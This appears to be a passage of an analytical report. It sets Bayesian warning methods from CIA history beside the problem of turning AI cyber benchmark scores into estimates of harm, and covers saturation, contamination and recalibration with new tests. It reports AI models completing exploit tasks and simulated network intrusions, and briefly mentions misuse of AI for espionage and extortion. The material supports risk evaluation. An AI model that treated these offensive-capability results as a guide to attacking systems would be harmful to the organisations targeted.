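The CIA became interested in the method partly because of experiments at the University of Michigan. Students read about a series of events and gave a likelihood ratio for each, comparing several possible wars with peace. When these ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the students typically put the overall odds at only 2 to 1. Zlotnick took this as a sign that people draw weaker conclusions than their own reading of the evidence supports. The students' caution may have been partly justified, since the events in a story may not be independent. But students were also too cautious when they drew poker chips from a box, where the draws were independent.

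The agency tested the method both by replaying old crises and by following current ones.

| Trial | Question | Result of the Bayesian calculation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, replayed in 1967 | Will the Soviet Union send strategic missiles? | 9% in January 1962, 25% in mid-September, 50% in early October | It sent them |
| Korea, replayed in 1968 | Will China intervene on a large scale? | 10% in mid-September 1950, 75% in mid-November | It did |
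| Soviet–Chinese border, live in September 1969 | Will the Soviet Union attack within the month? | Lower than direct estimates for five of six analysts | No attack |
| Middle East, live from 1974 to 1976 | Will hostilities begin within 30 days? | Moved towards "no" sooner than direct estimates | No such hostilities |

In the Cuban replay, analysts also rated the reliability of each piece of evidence. They used this rating, *r*, as an exponent, so that a likelihood ratio *L* became *L*ʳ. For example, they judged that hints of new Cuban military strength were 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming, with a reliability of 0.5, which gives an adjusted ratio of about 1.22. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union had a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which gives 0.86. Together, the two items raised the odds by only 6 per cent.

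After combining related reports, the analysts had few pieces of evidence left, so the starting odds strongly influenced the result. From January to early October 1962, the evidence raised the odds tenfold, from 1:10 to even. If the analysts had started at 1:100, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only 9 per cent. Zlotnick suggests that in such cases analysts might do best to report how far the evidence has shifted the odds.

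The odds moved further in the Korean replay, where the later evidence raised the odds of a large intervention 27-fold, from 1:9 to 3:1. *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020) describes how the researchers converted the wording of reports from 1950 into numbers, with "almost certainly not" becoming 10 per cent. Grabo believes that the warning analysts who had studied the indications most thoroughly would have gone as high as 5:1 without any formula. Both the 3:1 and 5:1 figures were produced in hindsight. The researchers tried to use only what analysts had believed at the time, but they knew how each crisis had ended and did not have to work through a large volume of new reports under pressure.

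The 1969 trial, which Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, avoided hindsight. Six analysts began with estimates of the chance of a Soviet attack ranging from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into a master list of roughly independent events. The analysts judged how likely each event was with and without a coming attack, and the organisers used these judgements to calculate new probabilities of attack. For comparison, the analysts also estimated the overall probability directly.

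For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate was always lower than the direct one. No attack came, so the lower estimates were more accurate. The sixth analyst, who had started at 85 per cent, always had higher Bayesian estimates. This is weak evidence that the Bayesian method produces better forecasts, because any procedure that lowered the estimates would have done well that month. The trial was more useful for explaining why analysts disagreed. For example, one had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war.

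In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer describes a project on the Middle East that began a year after the 1973 war. Analysts from several offices submitted items of evidence, received a combined list and rated each item privately. If analysts thought two items overlapped, the organisers asked them to rate only one. In a simplified example, the Israeli finance minister says that the economy is one of "war and scarcity". An analyst rates this statement 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it is not, which raises the chance of attack from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.

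Some analysts in earlier projects adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. The organisers largely stopped this by removing names from the Bayesian charts and giving analysts a separate chart for their hunches.

Schweitzer concedes that the method's predictive value remained unknown because no major attack occurred. Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. Next week's situation is usually much like today's, so researchers need many live trials to catch a few surprises, and they can't know in advance which crises will produce them.

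Analysts can also use the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis without a formula. Robert Folker (2000) tested this kind of structured comparison on two well-documented international scenarios. According to a footnote in Grabo's book, the experiment indicates that analysts familiar with such methods have an advantage.

### Which probability to ask for

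P(indicator | attack) and P(attack | indicator) can be very different. Suppose an indicator appears before 90 per cent of attacks and in 30 per cent of periods without an attack. If the prior chance of attack is 10 per cent, seeing the indicator raises it only to 25 per cent. Experts who estimate P(attack | indicator) directly have to allow for how rare attacks are and for everything else already known, but they can leave both to Bayes' rule if they estimate P(indicator | attack) instead. Zlotnick adds that analysts who only judge how well the evidence fits each hypothesis have less need to defend their earlier forecasts.

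Judging how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis works best when the hypothesis would cause the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms, but becomes confusing when the evidence may change the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to give this warning if missiles were coming, so an analyst applying the method mechanically would raise the odds of a shipment, even though the warning was meant to deter one. Zlotnick suggests that the analyst instead suppose the chance of a shipment was 50 per cent before the warning and estimate what it would be afterwards. An answer of 40 per cent gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3, and the analyst can multiply the actual odds by this ratio.

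Both kinds of question are useful for judging AI risk. An AI model's ability helps produce its test score, so experts can judge how likely that score would be with and without the ability, as the Guadeloupe panel did for earthquakes and their hidden cause. The ability is also a possible cause of later crime, so for this step it is easier to ask directly how likely harm would be if the model had the ability.

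Overlapping benchmarks can lead to double counting, just as overlapping reports can. If an AI model does well on two similar sets of hacking puzzles, the second result may add little evidence about its ability to attack a real company. Indicators also need revising. American analysts refined their lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Schweitzer's team periodically discarded old evidence and updated its starting probabilities. The probability of harm assigned to a benchmark score needs similar revision as attackers and defences change, even if the benchmark stays the same.

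## What happens when AI models reach the top of the benchmark

Experts' estimates also go out of date when the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that leading AI models score at or near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Cybench became saturated about four months after Murray and colleagues published their cyber risk models in December 2025.

### From 12.5 to 100 per cent on Cybench

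| AI model | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 12.5% | 40 tasks, no hints |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 20% | 35.9% with ten attempts at each task |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Autumn 2025 | 55% | 37 tasks; 76.5% with ten attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 tasks, ten trials of each |

The first two scores come from Murray and colleagues, who took the GPT-4o score from the original tests by Zhang and colleagues. The figures for ten attempts come from Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). The last row comes from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview.

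The rise is far too large for differences in test conditions to explain, but the final score needs qualification. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete every task in Cybench. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, all of which the model completed, because the company's testing infrastructure could not handle the rest. Anthropic also found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so Anthropic's earlier scores may be slightly too low. AI World reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 100 per cent when given thirty attempts at each task.

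Ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence that an AI model is reliable on any single task. A model that solves a task 90 per cent of the time would still have about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten trials. But Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 trials, and the chance of that would be less than 5 per cent if its average success rate were below 99 per cent. It therefore meets the standard of reliability in the experts' question, at least on average across tasks.

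Murray and colleagues modelled a "saturated" case, in which attackers have an AI model that can solve nearly every task in both of the study's benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In practice, this means solving the Randsubware task in Cybench and the Pytorch task in BountyBench. Mythos Preview probably meets the Cybench condition. Anthropic's cyber results for the model do not include BountyBench, so they don't show whether it meets the other condition.

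Even the Cybench half depends on the conversion rule. Murray and colleagues counted missing tasks as failures when they converted Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. The same rule would place Mythos Preview at the 35th of 42 tasks, below Randsubware at the 38th, so the model would miss the saturated level despite failing none of the tasks it was given. The rule was a reasonable precaution for a model in the middle of the scale, but it makes little sense for one at the top.

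### What a full score leaves out

Full marks on a benchmark show that an AI model's ability is at or above the level of the hardest tasks, but not how far above. Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value is at or beyond some limit. For example, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for a person who weighs 150 kilograms and one who weighs 200.

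Models that score near the top of a benchmark can still differ widely in ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both did extremely well on Cybench, although Opus 4.6 may have needed more attempts. Anthropic also tested whether they could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. An expert who knew only the Cybench scores would have had almost no reason to expect this difference.

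The mapping therefore gives a lower bound for an AI model with full marks, provided that more ability never means less harm. Suppose experts put the chance of harm at 60 per cent for an AI model exactly at the ceiling, and would put it at 85 per cent for one well above it. If half of the AI models with full marks are at the ceiling and half are well above it, the right estimate for a model about which nothing else is known is

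0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 85% = 72.5%

A year later, four fifths of them may be well above the ceiling:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%

A developer that had promised stronger safeguards above 75 per cent would now need them, even though the score has not changed. If the developer takes the value directly from the mapping, it will get 60 per cent both times.

Saturation can also begin well before 100 per cent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that faulty tasks can make a perfect score impossible. The newer test ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities and requires the AI model to use them to run arbitrary code, but its makers estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70 per cent of them. Epoch AI therefore treats 65 per cent as the maximum score. An AI model that succeeded on 440 tasks would have a raw score of 49 per cent but would have solved about three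 quarters of the solvable tasks. If the maximum is 65 per cent, a safety rule triggered by a raw score of 70 per cent would never take effect.

AI models that solve every task can still be compared by how much time or computing they use. A model that needs little is probably more capable than one that needs a lot. AISI's token limit applies this idea, but it stops separating models once they all succeed within the limit. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 did so on five of them.

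### Contamination and changes in the world

A benchmark may also mislead because an AI model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training, which researchers call contamination. This raises the model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in 2024 by choosing recent competitions, and nearly half of their tasks appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff of all but one of the AI models they tested. That protection weakens as developers train new models on later data, since the tasks have been public since 2024.

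Contamination probably explains little of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because the model also found previously unknown flaws in real software, which can't have been in its training data. Contamination could still explain some of the Cybench score. The usual check is to write new tasks of similar difficulty and keep them private. If an AI model does much worse on them, it probably memorised part of the old test.

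The mapping can also fail because the world changes while the test and the AI models' ability stay the same. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both locking and stealing its victims' data, which now increasingly only steals it. For such a group, an estimate of how much AI helps with locking files is no longer useful. Better defences would also make the old estimates too high at every score.

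| Problem | Scores affected | Error in the estimated harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The top of the scale | Too low | Harder tasks, with new estimates for them |
| Contamination | Any | Too high | New, private tasks |
| Change in the world | All | Either direction | New estimates for the old tasks |

These errors can partly cancel. If defences have improved since 2025 and AI models have passed the ceiling, the old figure for the saturated case might be about right, but only by luck.

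### The harder tests of 2026

By the time Mythos Preview appeared, its makers no longer considered Cybench informative enough about leading AI models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company had already found public cyber benchmarks "useless" by the end of 2025, and that its AI agents had beaten every one of them within four weeks. Armadin has an interest in saying so because it sells AI-based attack testing, but Meserole also describes many public cyber benchmarks as close to saturation.

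Saturated tests had already confused the public debate. Sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no great advance because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the models appeared tied because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on many of the tests were too close to the maximum to show a difference.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of cyber ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests on which models could still score higher, such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for each of 16 capabilities an attacker can gain from a flaw. An AI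 model that gains some of these capabilities therefore scores higher than one that gains none, whereas Cybench's main score gives zero to both partial progress and no progress.

The index mostly measures how well an AI model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so there was no usable indicator for this important part of an attack.

Longer simulated attacks are closer to what the risk models describe. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. In Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other AI model succeeded in any. Neither simulation has active defenders, and in both the attacker starts inside the network. AISI is now adding defences and building new simulations.

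Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, makes a similar benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2 for Mythos Preview and zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Irregular told Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable, but a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that each developer's scores come from a unique set of tasks. Both can be true if Irregular matched the sets for difficulty, but comparisons between developers then depend on how closely the sets match.

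In late June Irregular released another benchmark. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, it measures whether AI models can run code on a remote machine, raise their privileges and reach a restricted network. These abilities closely match three steps of the ransomware case, including the spread through a network, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench indicated well. A benchmark chosen because models have reached the top of the old one may therefore also be a better indicator.

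METR has had to extend its software tests repeatedly. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, which reduced the upper limit of its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But it had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Forecasts of the trend are therefore less sensitive to such errors than a mapping from scores to harm, which depends on the level of the horizons.

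Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe model capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AI models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

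Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they conflict with Murray and colleagues' condition that an indicator's scoring must not change. A program that checks for a flag will give the same result in five years, but a panel of researchers may score the same work differently, especially if its idea of a useful evaluation shifts as AI models improve. Evaluators may increasingly have to choose between tests that saturate quickly and tests whose scoring changes over time.

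### Putting old and new tests on one scale

When a harder test replaces a full one, risk modellers need to know where its scores belong on the old scale. Schools face the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams, and they solve it with item response theory. In its simplest version, each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty *b*, and

P(the AI model solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

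An AI model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The table gives three hypothetical AI models' chances of success on the hardest task of an old test (difficulty 2) and on a typical task of a new test (difficulty 5).

| Ability of the AI model | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 7 | 99% | 88% |

The two stronger AI models are 4 points apart on the old task and 38 points apart on the new one. The weakest AI model links the two tests. Its success rate on the old task implies an ability of 2, and its 5 per cent on the new task implies a difficulty about 3 units above that ability, or 5. If evaluators ran the new test only on AI models with full marks on the old one, they could rank those models but couldn't tell how much harder the new tasks are than the old ones.

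Evaluators should therefore run each new test on some older AI models while developers still offer them. They also need many attempts. If the weakest model solves the new task in five of 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11 per cent, which puts the task's difficulty between about 4.1 and 6.1. That range is about as wide as the 2-unit difference between the two stronger AI models.

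The method can also test whether the time humans take to solve a task is a good measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied it to 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, most of the gap between the pilot's 7-minute and 42-minute tasks represents little progress in AI, even though group A's average rose from 28 to 42 per cent between the two.

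Even a common scale isn't enough to estimate how much harm an AI model with an ability of 7 would do. The experts' highest estimate applies to an ability of about 2, so if their curve were extended to 7, the estimate there would be determined by the curve's formula, not by the experts. Like the hidden capability factor, the scale also depends on the assumption that a single ability explains success on both tests, which is doubtful when the old tasks are short puzzles and the new ones are long attacks on a network.

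Anthropic's Firefox test shows that tasks do not always have a single order of difficulty. Most successful attacks relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them to make the test harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did better, although in the simple version of the theory removing the best opportunities should never help. Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that without them it explored others with more success.

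When models reach the top of a benchmark, organisers have to ask experts for estimates on new tasks. They should also include at least one task from the old benchmark. Suppose the first panel put the chance of harm at 60 per cent for that task and the new panel puts it at 50. The organisers then know they can't simply attach the new estimates to the end of the old curve. The difference may come from better defences or from a more sceptical panel, and the experts' written reasons should help to show which.

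### Comparing the estimates with real harm in 2026

Once AI models reach the level that experts were asked to imagine, it would be useful to check the experts' estimates against what happened. The clearest change in 2026 is in the number of known software flaws. Epoch AI reported that recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. For software in general, Clubic reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

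Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, the number they exploit grows with the total. At 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. That increase does not show that harm doubled, because one widely exploited flaw can do more damage than hundreds of obscure ones.

The number of flaws found is an even poorer measure of harm, because defenders found many of them, and repairing a flaw before anyone attacks it reduces future harm. The organisations in Epoch AI's sample had used Mythos Preview to secure their own software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners, which offered up to $100 million in computing credits. Epoch AI notes that the extra spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and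 raised four false alarms.

Losses would be a better test, but the FBI normally publishes the losses Americans report for each year the following spring, so there is no figure for 2026 yet. That figure will also be hard to compare with the estimates. At the hardest anchor, the ransomware experts' medians implied that if every group had full access to the AI model, there would be 12,000 attempted attacks a year, compared with 2,000 without AI. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, so most criminals presumably didn't have that access. If only a tenth of the predicted increase occurred as a result, there would be 3,000 attempts. If the average payment also halved, as it did between 2024 and 2025, total ransoms would fall by a quarter even though AI had increased attempts by half.

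The calm after GPT-5.5's launch is only weak evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, though some people took it as a sign that they were. Suppose the chance of an obvious cyber catastrophe within two months was 5 per cent if the warnings were right and 1 per cent if they were wrong. Two months without one would then be 95 per cent likely if the warnings were right and 99 per cent likely if they were wrong, so the calm should hardly change anyone's mind.

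Documented cases can test narrower claims. In the risk models of December 2025, simulated experts expected that year's AI to reduce the harm from top-level state espionage. They lowered several nodes slightly, and together these changes greatly reduced the total. Part of the fall came from their narrow ranges, but they also argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it disrupted a partly AI-automated espionage campaign, which it attributes to a state. One campaign can't establish how much AI helped, but at least one capable group evidently thought the tools were worth using. Anthropic also caught a criminal using Claude to run a large extortion scheme that would previously have needed a team. Both cases came before any AI model got full marks on Cybench, so a mapping that showed no uplift below the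 top score would have been wrong.

The simulated experts did better when reasoning about attacks on large infrastructure. They thought the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to saturate the benchmark probably could. Mythos Preview later wrote working exploits for real software. This supports inferring a model's ability from its score, but the inference from ability to crime remains untested.

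### When to retire a mapping

Murray and colleagues accept that risk models of cybercrime will need constant updating and eventual replacement. Without a rule for when to do this, people may keep using an old figure because nothing marks it as old. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, continued to show a figure of 55 per cent for Cybench, attributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a note that it had not changed for six months. A table of harm probabilities should carry an expiry date to give readers a similar warning.

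Setting the date by forecasting when AI models will reach the top is risky. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks of up to about 45 minutes. The slowest task took just under 25 hours, about five doublings longer. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on its own hacking tasks doubled every eight months. At that rate, models would have reached the top of Cybench in early 2029. AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months would have given autumn 2027. A straight line through the scores of 20 and 55 per cent would have given June 2026, which was the closest of the three but still two months late.

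These comparisons are rough, since AISI's tasks differ from Cybench's, but all three forecasts underestimated progress, which is the more dangerous error. Similarly, in January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that METR's longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within about two months Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative. It therefore seems wiser to choose a short fixed period, such as six months, and to renew the mapping early if progress is fast. The volcano committee on Montserrat met about every six months, and a renewal that finds no change could be brief.

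The early renewal needs a trigger score low enough to leave time for the work. Between autumn 2025 and April 2026, the best Cybench score rose by about 7.5 points a month. If a new elicitation takes three months, it must begin while the best score is at least 22 points below the top, so a trigger of 75 per cent would be about right. Scores from repeated attempts can give an earlier warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 76.5 per cent with ten attempts by October 2025, which would have triggered new estimates two months before Murray and colleagues published theirs. On benchmarks with faulty tasks, organisers should measure the distance from the highest achievable score instead of from 100 per cent.

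A developer still has to make decisions after the old mapping expires and before new estimates arrive, so it should not go without an estimate in the meantime. If its AI model has full marks and defences have not clearly improved, it can treat the old estimate for a full score as a minimum and keep the safeguards for that level.

New panels should also consider tasks that no AI model can yet do, such as completing a cyber range while defenders try to detect and stop the intrusion. At least two anchors should lie above the best current AI model, since a single release may pass one of them. The panel could also estimate the probability of harm from an AI model that never fails at any hacking task. No AI model can surpass that anchor, so it gives the mapping an upper limit. If the experts put the probability at 90 per cent for such a model and 60 per cent for the hardest task in the test, the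 probability for an AI model with full marks must lie between the two.
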